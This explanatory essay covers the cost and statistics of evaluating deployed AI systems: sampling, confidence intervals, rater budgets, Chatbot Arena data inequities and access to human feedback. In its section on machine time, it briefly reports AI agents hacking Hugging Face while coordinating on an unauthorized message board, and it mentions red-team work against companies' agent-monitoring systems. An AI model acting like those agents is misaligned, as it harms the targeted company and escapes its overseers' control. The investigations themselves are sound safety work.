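# Evaluating deployed AI systems with a small budget for human judgment

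## What is being measured, and why people have to be asked

Ethical evaluation of an AI system means trying to find out whether the system treats the people it affects acceptably. Evaluators usually study a deployed system, meaning an AI system in real use together with its users, rules and surroundings, rather than a model tested alone. They can compute some of what they want to know, but they have to ask people for the rest, which takes time and money.

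Suppose software decides where on a city's electricity network to install batteries, solar inverters and similar equipment. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at MIT and the defense company Saab, works through this case. It computes four numbers for each plan: its total cost, the evenness of voltage across the network, the service it gives to rural and under-served areas, and the network's ability to keep voltages above a safe threshold. Each is an objective metric, a quantity computed from the outcome of a run. Two engineers with the same simulator and the same formulas will get the same four numbers.

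The metrics alone cannot show whether a plan is fair. MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems* describes a low-cost plan that leaves disadvantaged neighborhoods more exposed to outages than richer ones. The metric called "Fairness", one of four, measures only how much voltage varies from place to place. A network can have nearly uniform voltage on an ordinary day and still have one district that loses power first when a line fails. People have to judge how much extra cost is worth accepting to protect that district, because no simulator output contains the answer.

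People judge the same system differently. An explainer by the same team, *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?*, contrasts a community advocate, who cares most about voltage in low-income areas, with a grid engineer worried about faults and a budget office worried about cost. Parashar and colleagues also ran their method for two simulated parties. The best plan for the party that put under-served areas first was expensive, while the best plan for the party that put cost first was cheap and served those areas poorly.

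A stakeholder is a person or group affected by the system, whose values the evaluation should reflect. A rater is a person paid or asked to judge cases. One human judgment is one person's rating of one case, or choice between two cases. A consultant who scores grid plans for a regulator is a rater, while the family in the district without power is a stakeholder who may never have been asked. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat the evaluation of generative AI as a problem of social-science measurement, and want stakeholders with different perspectives to help debate the concepts themselves. That seems right for a word like "fair", because if the regulator alone defines it, careful rating afterwards will not fix the definition.

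### The model alone and the system in use

Good judgments still mislead when they are about the wrong thing. It is easiest to test a model on its own, by sending it a fixed list of questions, but the results can be far from what people achieve when they use the model. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference using ten medical scenarios written by doctors. Three language models, given a full scenario, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 members of the British public, some of whom consulted the same models. The people who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group that mostly used web search or their own knowledge.

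The transcripts explain part of the gap. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Users also failed to take up correct suggestions. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and newer ones may be better at getting users to mention a missing symptom. A test of the model alone cannot show whether they are, because the result also depends on the user.

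The same model can behave differently depending on how it is accessed. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patients' questions to two GPT versions, both through the ChatGPT website and through the API, the programming interface that most researchers use. GPT-5.3 asked the user for more information in 76% of runs on the website and 54% through the API, while GPT-5.4 did so in 52% of runs on the website and 77% through the API. Clinical content varied much less. But a request for more information might have helped Bean's participants, and an auditor who used the API would have misjudged how often real users get one.

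NIST, the US standards agency, tried to measure such gaps directly in a pilot (NIST, 2025). It tested applications with a pre-defined set of prompts, with red teamers (people who try to make the application break its rules), and with ordinary testers in realistic settings. Trained annotators scored the risk from 0 to 10. A meal planner scored 6.30 on the pre-defined prompts but 3.56 in realistic use, so the prompts overstated its risk. They understated the risk of an application for discussing television without spoilers, which scored 2.29 on the prompts and 3.58 in realistic use. The testers' own answers gave different scores, 5.00 for the television application and 2.03 for the meal planner. The pilot was small, but its results suggest that an expert's rating is not a safe substitute for a user's experience.

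Evaluators have been slow to study AI systems in use. As of December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations accounted for human–AI interaction, according to a count cited in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025). In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) found 28 deployments, in fields from education to law, where strong benchmark results did not make the system useful in practice. Methods are part of the problem. After three workshops and a literature review on monitoring deployed systems, NIST (2026) reported repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring.

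### Three difficulties

Parashar and colleagues give three reasons why ethical evaluation is hard, the first of which is that there is no ground truth. Someone grading fairness has at best other people's opinions to go by, rather than an answer key like the one for arithmetic.

Values also differ between people and change over time. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked over 400 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the pairs within and across sessions spread over up to two weeks. On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair between 6% and 20% of the time, more often when the pair involved harder trade-offs. Some of that is inattention or fatigue, which an evaluator should average out. Some may be people reconsidering, and an evaluator should respect those changes, but the choices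 alone are not enough to distinguish them from noise. Parashar and colleagues allow for noisy answers but assume that the criterion behind them stays fixed during testing. That assumption is fair for a short test, but if a system will run for years, evaluators have reason to ask people again.

The remaining difficulties are expense and what Parashar and colleagues call "disproportionate access to large-scale human feedback", meaning that some evaluators can reach many suitable people and others hardly any. In their formal statement of the problem, the tester has a fixed total budget, and every scenario (one specified situation in which the system is run or simulated) uses up part of it. A full evaluation budget also covers the human judgments. Sample efficiency is how much an evaluator learns per run or per judgment, and it matters most to those who can obtain few of either.

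### What an evaluator may want to know

A small budget forces a choice of question, because a set of cases that answers one question well may be useless for another.

To find out how often the system behaves badly, an evaluator needs cases drawn at random from real use. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe an audit of this kind at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi whose clinicians could ask a language model for feedback on a patient visit. Penda's quality team took 100 random cases and scored the model's feedback from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team gave 64 fives, 21 fours and 14 threes, set one case aside for lack of documentation, and found no unsafe response. Because the cases were drawn at random, their scores can be used to estimate the quality of the feedback in cases nobody read. Kaur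 (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues more generally that a harm rate always depends on how testers produced and scored the cases, as well as on the model.

An evaluator comparing two systems should give both the same cases. Hard cases then lower both scores, and much of the luck in the choice of cases cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this paired comparison generally, because it adds statistical power without requiring more cases. Pairing is seldom possible in live care, because each patient visit happens once, either with the tool or without it. Korom and colleagues therefore had to compare different visits, 39,849 in total, some by clinicians who had the tool and others by clinicians who did not.

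Checking random cases is a poor way to find out where a system fails. If a failure occurs once in a thousand conversations, a random sample of a hundred will miss it about nine times in ten. Red teamers search for such failures deliberately, and the SEED-SET method automates a related search for revealing scenarios. But the number of failures found this way no longer estimates how often the system fails. Determined experts may find forty failures in a system that rarely fails in ordinary use. Finding none doesn't prove that a system is safe either, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that bugs often escape red teams, particularly those with limited access or resources.

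Learning what the affected people value requires asking a sample of them, because giving one rater more cases reveals only that rater's values. The cases can be hypothetical. Keswani and colleagues invented kidney patients and, for most pairs of patients, drew each of eight features independently at random. This helps separate the weights a person gives to features such as waiting time and expected years of life.

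### A chatbot with 2,000 conversations and 100 judgments

Suppose a clinic runs a health-advice chatbot and wants to know what share of its advice is unacceptable. It has logs of 2,000 conversations and money for 100 judgments. For each judgment, a clinician reads one conversation and marks the advice acceptable or unacceptable. The clinicians are the raters, and the patients are the stakeholders.

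It should draw a random sample, in which each of the 2,000 conversations is equally likely to be chosen. If it reads only conversations that led to complaints, its estimate will probably be too high, and reading more of them will not help. This is bias, an error that pushes the estimate in one direction however many cases the evaluator adds.

A real study of the same subject shows that bias can come from which users are sampled and from what the rater sees. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 15,555 health conversations from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and rated about one in five as high-risk. The users were crowdworkers who agreed to share their histories for pay, so the figure is not a national rate, despite the large sample. When the researchers added what each user had revealed in earlier conversations, about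 one in four conversations that had looked safe turned out to be unsafe for that person. A clinician who reads a single conversation without the patient's history may therefore be too lenient.

The ratings in that study came from a machine judge, a language model that rates cases. An evaluator can check its ratings against human ones, which matters because the two can differ. In the Nairobi study, physicians' ratings showed 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, while GPT-4.1's ratings showed 22% fewer. A machine judge could still give a biased answer even if it rated all 2,000 of the clinic's conversations.

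Now suppose the clinicians read 100 random conversations and mark 20 as unacceptable. The estimate is 20%, but another random hundred might have given 16% or 25%. To say how far luck could have moved the figure, count each unacceptable conversation as 1 and each acceptable one as 0. The variance is the average squared distance of these scores from their mean, here 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.4. The standard error is the typical size of the gap that luck in sampling opens between the estimate and the truth. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of judgments:

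standard error = 0.4 / √100 = 0.04

95% confidence interval = 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.04, or about 12% to 28%

A confidence interval is a range computed so that it contains the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For the clinic, between 240 and 560 of the 2,000 conversations probably contain unacceptable advice. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of judgments, so halving it takes four times as many judgments.

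The calculation also depends on what the clinic wants the 20% to describe. NIST's *New Report* separates performance on a fixed set of questions from performance across the wider population they represent. If the clinic cares only about the 2,000 logged conversations, it has already read a twentieth of them, and the standard error shrinks slightly, to 0.039. If it cares about next month's patients, the standard error remains 0.04, and the clinic must still assume that next month will resemble the logs. The clinic also learns less from several conversations with one patient than from the same number with different patients. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that allowing for such grouping more than tripled the standard error on some popular tests. The result also depends on whether the clinic counts conversations or users. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, one conversation in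 five was high-risk, yet more than half of the users in every country had received at least one high-risk response.

Correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two quantities rise and fall together. If the clinic tests a new version of the chatbot on the same patient questions as the old one, the two sets of scores will probably correlate, because some questions are hard for both. With a correlation of 0.5 and equally variable scores, the variance of the difference between the versions is half what it would be with separate questions. A machine judge can help for a similar reason. If its ratings of the 100 sampled conversations rise and fall with the clinicians' ratings, then its ratings of the other 1,900 carry some information about what clinicians would have said, even if it is too harsh or too lenient on average.

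## What an evaluation costs

The clinic's 100 judgments are only part of what it has to pay for. Before a clinician can judge anything, someone has to decide what "unacceptable" means, write it down clearly enough that two clinicians will apply it alike, and get the conversations out of the logs. A short formula covers most of the bill:

total cost = F + n(r + k·j)

One round of evaluation costs F + n(r + k·j). F is the cost of agreeing on criteria and building the test, and it doesn't depend on how many cases people judge. Each of the n cases costs r to produce, and k raters judge each case at a price of j per judgment. When the system changes, the evaluator has to pay n(r + k·j) again, and sometimes part of F.

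The proportions vary widely between projects. Conversations already in a log cost almost nothing to produce, but a physical trial or a long simulation can make r the largest cost. A specialist's judgment may cost hundreds of times as much as a machine judge's.

### The bill for the chatbot

The prices in this example are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose a clinician costs $90 an hour and takes ten minutes to read and mark a conversation, so j is $15. Removing names and other identifying details costs $1 per conversation, so r is $1. One clinician reads each conversation, so k is 1. Two employees each spend a month writing the criteria, trying them out and preparing the forms. At $5,000 per person-month, F is $10,000.

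total cost = $10,000 + 100 × ($1 + 1 × $15) = $11,600

The clinicians' judgments account for $1,500 of this, or 13%. To halve its standard error, the clinic needs 400 judgments, four times as many, which raises the total by 41% to $16,400. But a clinic that has already paid for its criteria is choosing between spending another $1,600 and another $6,400, and may well decide that it can't afford the larger sample.

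Hours may also be a better unit for the budget than money. A hundred judgments take about 17 hours of clinicians' time and 400 take about 67, and in a small clinic those hours would otherwise go to appointments. If only one doctor is qualified to judge the advice, that doctor's free time limits the number of judgments, whatever the hourly rate.

A judgment costs more when the rater has more to read. Giving the clinic's clinicians each patient's history would let them catch the kind of hidden risk that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found. If this doubled reading time to 20 minutes, the same $1,500 would buy 50 judgments, and the standard error would grow from 4 to 5.7 percentage points. This is probably a good trade, because the clinic can see the extra uncertainty in its confidence interval and allow for it, while reading more conversations without the histories would not reveal the error caused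 by leaving them out.

Raising k, the number of raters per case, is a less effective use of the budget here than rating more cases. In the chatbot example, the variance of a single judgment was 0.16. Suppose half of that comes from real differences between conversations and half from clinicians disagreeing about the same conversation. Having one clinician rate each of 100 conversations gives a standard error of 4 points. Having two clinicians rate each of 50 conversations costs nearly the same but gives a standard error of 4.9 points, because the second opinion reduces only the variance from disagreement, while the sample has half as many conversations.

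Second opinions become worthwhile when cases are expensive to produce. For a fixed budget, the number of raters per case that gives the most precise average is

k = √[(r / j) × (variance between raters / variance between cases)]

rounded to a whole number, and never below 1. With r at $1 and j at $15, the clinic should use one rater per conversation. If each case instead took a $60 simulation and the two variances were equal, two raters would be best. There is still a reason for the clinic to have a second clinician read perhaps 20 of its 100 conversations. Without some overlap it would never learn how often its clinicians disagree, and the extra readings cost only $300.

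### What goes into the fixed cost

The least certain figure in the example is the $10,000 for F. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) gives an idea of the work involved. The center, a Washington think tank, convened 30 experts to agree on how to evaluate generative AI in low- and middle-income countries. The playbook has four levels: whether the system performs as intended, whether people use it, whether it changes what they think and do, and whether their lives improve as a result.

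The first of those levels is closest to what the clinic wants to know. At this level, the evaluator writes a rubric listing the qualities a good answer must have and chooses a metric for each. The evaluator then assembles a "golden dataset" of ideal interactions to compare with the system's output, scores the output, studies the errors, automates the comparison and brings in red teamers. The playbook's minimum is two or three rubrics, at least one safety metric, a pass mark agreed before deployment, and a golden dataset of 30 to 50 items, with experts reviewing the system's responses to them.

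People must do most of this work, and it requires several kinds of expertise. Engineers lead it, with help from domain experts, product owners and user researchers, although one person may fill several of these roles. At the higher levels, user researchers and behavioral scientists lead the study of changes in behavior, while economists and other social scientists lead the study of final outcomes, which also requires a comparison group without the product. An organization that wants answers at all four levels spends roughly four times F.

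In December 2026 the center and its partners, the Agency Fund and IDinsight, published case studies of organizations that had done this work, introduced in *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools*. *導入生成式AI別只看算力成本 評估模型耗費人力才是預算大頭* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the case studies, gives the spending and labor for two of the five. Girl Effect, a nonprofit, reportedly spent $80 on model use for an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and 28 person-months setting up and carrying out the evaluation. Audere, a health nonprofit, reportedly spent more than 12 person-months building its evaluation framework and has technical costs of $500 for each quarterly round of basic evaluation.

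The gap would remain at any plausible salary. At only $1,000 per person-month, Girl Effect's 28 person-months would cost $28,000, or 350 times the model bill. At the $5,000 per person-month assumed for the clinic, Audere's framework cost at least $60,000. The technical costs of its quarterly rounds, at $2,000 a year, would take 30 years to reach $60,000.

These figures don't match the terms of the formula exactly. Girl Effect's 28 person-months cover both preparing and carrying out the evaluation, so some of them probably belong under judgments. Audere's $500 covers technical costs but not any staff time spent reading the results. Two nonprofits are also a weak basis for a general rule. Still, the clinic's two person-months look too low compared with either nonprofit's figure. If the clinic needed 12 person-months, as Audere did, its total would be $61,600, and the clinicians' judgments would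 make up about 2% of it.

The fixed cost is high partly because people have to agree on how to define quality. 林 reports that organizations found it hard to standardize their measures of quality, especially in health education, where experts, clinicians and ordinary users had to reconcile their views of a "good" or "safe" answer. Wallach and colleagues want stakeholders to join this debate about concepts, which takes up many people's time before anyone judges a case.

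Fuletra and You (2026), in *How AI evaluation works in practice*, interviewed organizations that build and run AI systems and found that expert work adds both fixed and per-case costs. At Adalat AI, which makes tools for courts, legal experts put together the datasets that define the desired output, which is a fixed cost. Without these datasets, the engineers often did not know what to aim for. At Intelehealth, a telemedicine nonprofit, physicians until recently reviewed most of the AI's diagnoses and treatment recommendations, a cost that grows with every case. The teams called expert review "slow, costly, and difficult to scale", but also unavoidable where the stakes are high.

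Intelehealth also gets judgments at almost no extra cost when its doctors edit or override the AI's suggestions during their normal work. It treats the extent of these changes as a sign of quality. These judgments are biased if doctors in a hurry let mediocre suggestions stand. The clinic can't collect such judgments on its chatbot, because the chatbot answers patients directly and no doctor sees the draft.

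Some organizations keep F down by putting off most of the evaluation. Cliniva, a women's health provider, built a WhatsApp chatbot that worked well enough and gave it to users for their reactions without first testing the model's output rigorously. Fuletra and You found that teams generally started with the uncertainty that mattered most to them, which for some was safety and for others was whether anyone would use the product. Delaying evaluation is sensible when the worst likely outcome is that people ignore the product, but with health advice it leaves users to discover the errors.

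Usage data can answer some of these questions without raters. 林 reports that Tabiya, another nonprofit, cut its user dropout rate from over 90% to 44% after changing its product, and that the share of women among users of FarmerChat, Digital Green's farming adviser, rose from 33% to 65% after a redesign. Software can count both from logs, so j is zero and n can be the total number of users. But people may keep coming back to a chatbot that gives them bad advice, so the clinic would still have to pay for judgments.

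### Paying again after each update

A rating applies to the version of the system that produced the answer. If the clinic's supplier replaces the underlying model, the clinicians' 100 judgments are still accurate for the old conversations but are weak evidence about next month's. Such a replacement can change the system's behavior substantially. The two GPT versions that Pu and colleagues compared differed widely in how often they asked users for more information.

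Over m rounds, the cost becomes

total cost = F + m × n(r + k·j) + upkeep

where upkeep is the work of revising criteria and replacing stale cases. If the clinic repeats its evaluation every quarter and ignores upkeep, the first year costs $10,000 + 4 × $1,600 = $16,400. This is exactly what a single round of 400 judgments would have cost. The single round gives a standard error of 2 points for one version of the chatbot, while the quarterly rounds give 4 points for each of four versions. For a system that changes often, the quarterly rounds are the better purchase, since a precise estimate for a version that patients no longer use has little value.

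The rubric, the forms, the raters' training and the reference set carry over from one round to the next, and the clinic can run the reference set again after every update. Having clinicians review the answers to 40 reference questions costs $600 per update, or $6,000 for ten updates in a year, which is a good reason to automate the comparison, as the playbook recommends. An automated check can warn the clinic that something has changed, but it can't replace the random sample, because the clinic picks reference questions for their importance and variety rather than at random.

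Product updates cause the most trouble for slow evaluations. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* estimates that a rigorous impact evaluation takes months or years, during which the product may change repeatedly. For studies of final outcomes, the playbook recommends testing one frozen version or a small number of versions, and recording which version each user had. Freezing the product makes the result easier to interpret, but users go without improvements while the study runs. The Center for Global Development argues that one-off evaluations miss the chance to improve a product continually, and favors continuous assessment. Continuous assessment spreads F over more rounds but makes judging a permanent expense. An organization that can pay for only one round of a large evaluation may get more from a smaller test that it can afford to repeat.

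### The cost of machine time

Reports on the cost of AI evaluation often give the price of computing, which can be tiny or huge and does not include the cost of human feedback.

Machine ratings would cost the clinic very little. Language model providers charge by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. Suppose a machine judge reads 4,000 tokens of instructions and a 1,000-token conversation, then writes a 200-token verdict. At assumed prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, each rating costs 1.8 cents. Rating all 2,000 conversations costs $36, less than three clinician judgments would cost.

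At a large company, even these small amounts add up. Microsoft's *Making evaluations cost-efficient* (October 2026) describes an evaluation service that makes hundreds of thousands of calls to machine judges a day. Its engineers moved the unchanging instructions to the top of each prompt so that the model could reuse earlier processing. Suppliers charge 50% to 90% less for reused input. On one kind of traffic, the reused share of the input rose from under 1% to about 70%. The engineers also had the judge score five or six criteria in one call, which cut the input by 61% to 71%. For the clinic, a 90% discount on the instructions would reduce the $36 to only about $14, so the engineer's afternoon would be better spent on the rubric.

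Such savings need checking, since reordering a judge's instructions may change its ratings. Microsoft compared scores before and after the reordering and they all matched, but it made only five to seven comparisons for each type of judge. If reordering changed one verdict in ten, seven comparisons would still show no difference almost half the time.

Machine time becomes a major expense when an evaluation covers a large group of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days, coordinating on an unauthorized message board. OpenAI spent 3 million GPU hours investigating the incident, according to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026). At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for a GPU, the type of chip that runs such models, that computing would cost $6 million.

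Only three people worked on METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026): two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and a contractor from Redwood Research. Other investigations in METR's *Updates* were similarly small. One employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents, and two people later spent three weeks on OpenAI's. The OpenAI work took about 1.5 person-months, compared with Girl Effect's 28. Few organizations could match the computing, though. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, a large sum for a nonprofit, and $6 million would use up a twelfth of it.

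These investigations establish what agents did and how. An evaluator who also wants to know whether the people affected find a system's behavior acceptable has to pay to collect their opinions, in addition to paying for GPU hours.

### Which costs better methods can cut

Several methods get more out of a small evaluation budget by changing different terms of the formula. Most also add some preparation.

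| Method | What it reduces | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting machine judgments with a few human ones | Human judgments needed for a given precision | A machine rating of every case, and work on the judge's instructions |
| Choosing which cases people judge | Number of cases that raters have to read | A selection rule, and software to apply it |
| Learning values from a few comparisons | Number of questions put to each stakeholder | A statistical model of preferences |
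| Choosing which scenarios to run | Number of runs, and the judgments that go with them | A simulator or other test setup, and a way to predict which runs will be informative |
| Using language models in place of people | Price of each answer | A comparison with real people's answers |

None of these methods reduces F by much, because the clinic must still decide what counts as unacceptable advice. This limits the savings on a first evaluation. Getting the same precision from half as many conversations would save the clinic $800 out of $11,600, or 7%, and paying an engineer to set up the method could easily cost that much. Over three years of quarterly rounds, it would save $9,600 out of $29,200, almost a third. The methods therefore suit evaluators who will repeat the test many times, or who have a harder time finding qualified raters than money.

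The most direct way to lower F is to share it. *About this playbook*, the home page of the development playbook, links to free tools and templates, and a second clinic could start from the first clinic's rubric instead of writing its own. How much this saves depends on how alike the two clinics are. 林 reports that general public benchmarks mostly don't fit specialized settings, and a rubric from a city hospital may be written for patients who can see a specialist the same day. If the second clinic's patients can't, it has to ask its own clinicians and patients what safe advice would be.

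## Who can obtain human feedback

A second clinic can at least ask its own clinicians and patients, but many evaluators have nobody to ask, because someone else has the conversation records or because very few people are qualified to judge them.

The first clinic owns its chatbot's logs, so it can draw 100 of the 2,000 conversations at random. A patients' association that had heard of 12 cases of bad advice could not measure the failure rate, because it wouldn't know how many conversations there were or how many patients got bad advice and never complained. It could ask the chatbot its own questions and judge the answers, but patients may ask quite different questions. Owners also get human judgments from ordinary use of the system, as Intelehealth does when its doctors edit the AI's suggestions. Outsiders rarely see these judgments.

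### Large and small developers

Chatbot Arena is a public website, started in 2023, where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's place on a widely followed leaderboard. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies received most of this feedback, even though the votes are free for small and large developers alike. They combined records of 2 million of these contests, called battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

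"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated each developer's share of Chatbot Arena's data from the number of battles its models had appeared in. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google had 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had a combined 29.7%, and the 41 fully open-source models had 8.9%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8%, which was 68 times the combined share of leading academic and nonprofit labs.

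The number of battles is an imperfect measure of how much data a developer receives. Each battle sends one prompt to two models, so the same prompt can count for two developers. A developer that serves its own model sees every prompt the model receives, while one whose model runs on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data from its battles. The true gap may therefore be wider than the estimate. But a company that enters more models will play more battles even if the Arena treats every company alike.

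The sampling rates are better evidence of unequal treatment. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no model from Reka, a startup, took part in more than 3.3%. The Arena's organizers had committed in December 2024 to a consistent sampling rate across models.

The Arena also let some developers test unreleased models under false names and publish only the score they preferred. In the first three months of 2025, Singh and colleagues traced 27 of these models to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 to Google, and none to academic labs.

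Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even when the model variants are identical. Each score depends on the model's strength and on chance differences in who voted on what, and chance has usually raised the highest score. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If those margins represent 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

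The paper's simulations show larger gains, but the reported figures are inconsistent. The gain is about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Given the noise in the real experiment, gains of that size would have to come mostly from real differences between variants. Two different versions of a larger model did score 1,059 and 1,097. A developer that releases the better version has improved its product, so part of the gain is legitimate, but a rival that can submit only one version can't test several and pick the best.

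Arena data is also useful for training. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, with none, 30% or 70% of it from the Arena. On 500 difficult Arena prompts, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of contests against a fixed opponent. A language model judged these contests, so they are weaker evidence about human preferences. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the copy with the most Arena data scored slightly lower than the copy with none. The Arena data apparently helped the model suit the Arena's users without making it better overall.

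Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared less often than its rivals. They recommended that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit how many private variants each developer can test at a time, for example to three. LMArena, the organization that runs the leaderboard, disputed the findings when the paper came out in April 2025. It replied that any developer was free to submit more models, so testing more of them was not unfair to others. It also said it made no sense to publish scores for models the public could not use. It was more open to changing how it sampled models and said it would design a new method.

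The reply does not address the selection problem. A developer that tests 27 variants and publishes one still benefits from luck until new votes outweigh the old ones. The estimates describe the Arena up to early 2025 and do not show how it divides votes now.

A small developer without this traffic cannot measure small differences between versions of its own model. On the Arena's scale, a lead of 17 points means winning about 52.4% of votes. The confidence interval around such a result typically excludes a tie only after roughly 1,600 votes directly comparing the two versions. A large company can collect these votes from volunteers, but a small one has to pay raters or release a version without knowing whether users prefer it.

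### Languages, regions and scarce experts

Free feedback also comes mostly from speakers of a few languages. Singh and colleagues report that 43.5% of Arena prompts were in languages other than English in January 2025, up from 23.9% in April 2023. But if a language accounts for one prompt in a thousand, a public release of 100,000 battles contains about 100 in that language, spread over many pairs of models. A developer who serves speakers of that language cannot use so few battles to measure which model they prefer, although the same release may contain enough English battles to rank those models well in English.

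The Center for Global Development's *Cutting Through the Noise* calls for more research on evaluating models in low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training. It also describes nonprofits that struggle to hire and keep engineers, and calls for evaluation tools that support voice models for people with low literacy. These problems compound each other. For example, evaluating an AI farming adviser that answers spoken questions in a low-resource language requires raters who speak the language and know the local crops, as well as an engineer to set up playback of the recordings.

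Some fields have many willing raters and others have almost none. Software developers are overrepresented among the Arena's users. Singh and colleagues report that one release of 33,000 conversations contained no questions that mentioned Chaucer but dozens about *Star Trek*. A company building a coding assistant can find thousands of competent judges among its users. A clinic with one qualified doctor can measure how often that doctor rejects the chatbot's advice, but would need more doctors to measure how often they disagree about it.

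Evaluators also struggle to get enough feedback when a system affects only a small group. If 40 people in a country have a certain rare disease and six agree to take part, an evaluator can report what those six think, but the share of all 40 who find the system acceptable remains very uncertain. A larger budget cannot increase the number of patients. Some evaluators ask language models to imitate people they cannot reach, but they need feedback from some of those people to check whether the imitation is accurate.

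### Public collections of feedback

Evaluators who cannot collect their own feedback can reuse what others have published. One of the best-known collections is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through an online research platform, asked them about their backgrounds and what they wanted from AI, and had them rate answers in 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. Each rating is linked to the person who gave it, so an evaluator can check, for example, whether older and younger participants prefer different answers.

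The number of countries makes the coverage look better than it is. An average of 20 people is too few to describe a country, and most countries have fewer because the designers recruited larger samples in Britain and the United States. Almost all the conversations are in English. People who don't speak English or don't sign up for paid online studies are largely missing, and they may be the people a farming or health service is meant to reach.

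*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a newer collection that covers fewer countries in more depth. It contains almost 200,000 comparisons, made in several languages by people in five countries. This is enough to study differences within each country, but speakers of most of the world's languages are still absent.

The ratings in these collections become outdated quickly. PRISM's participants rated models from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about the quality of today's answers. The questions people ask also change. Only 7.3% of the Arena prompts from December 2024 were repeated exactly the next month, and Russian's share of prompts had grown from 1% to 15.7% in 20 months. People's stated values probably last longer than their opinions of particular answers, though Keswani and colleagues' participants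 did not always repeat their choices.

The clinic could use PRISM to get an idea of which kinds of answers people disagree about, and so which questions to put in its rubric. But none of the PRISM participants used the clinic's chatbot, so the clinic can't learn its failure rate from their data.

### Legal access and donated conversations

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines. The European Commission designates these services, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests and studying systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025.

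AI chatbots don't fit this law well, because it was written for services that spread users' content to the public or search the web, and a private conversation with a chatbot does neither. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in 2025, well above the threshold, but the duties apply only after a service is designated. Even then, a company could argue that the duties cover only the conversations in which the chatbot searched. The clinic's chatbot will never have 45 million users, so Article 40 does not help the patients' association.

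Users can also donate their own conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected health conversations this way. Researchers don't need the company's permission, and they can see what one person asked over several months. But donors choose whether to take part. People may withhold their most private conversations, and those who had a bad experience may be more eager to donate.

A worst-case calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the clinic's chatbot has 400 users, 100 of them give their conversations to the patients' association, and 20 of those 100 received unacceptable advice. The true share could be anywhere from 5% (20 of 400), if none of the other 300 received such advice, to 80% (320 of 400), if all of them did. It is probably far from both extremes, but the donated conversations alone can't narrow the range. To do that, the association would have to find out how donors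 differ from other patients, or persuade more patients to donate.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outsiders who tested the most advanced models used to see little of what the developer saw. They often received only the final version, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Such testing left out models that the company used internally and the procedures meant to control them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

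The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, set out what it would take for such work to be credible. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), has more than 100 signatories and lists five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent and control what they write. The companies they evaluate do not own them, do no other significant business with them and do not pay them according to their findings.
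- Each company admits several organizations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to limited redactions within a fixed time.
- Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including funding that survives an unwelcome finding.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, including candid conversations with them.

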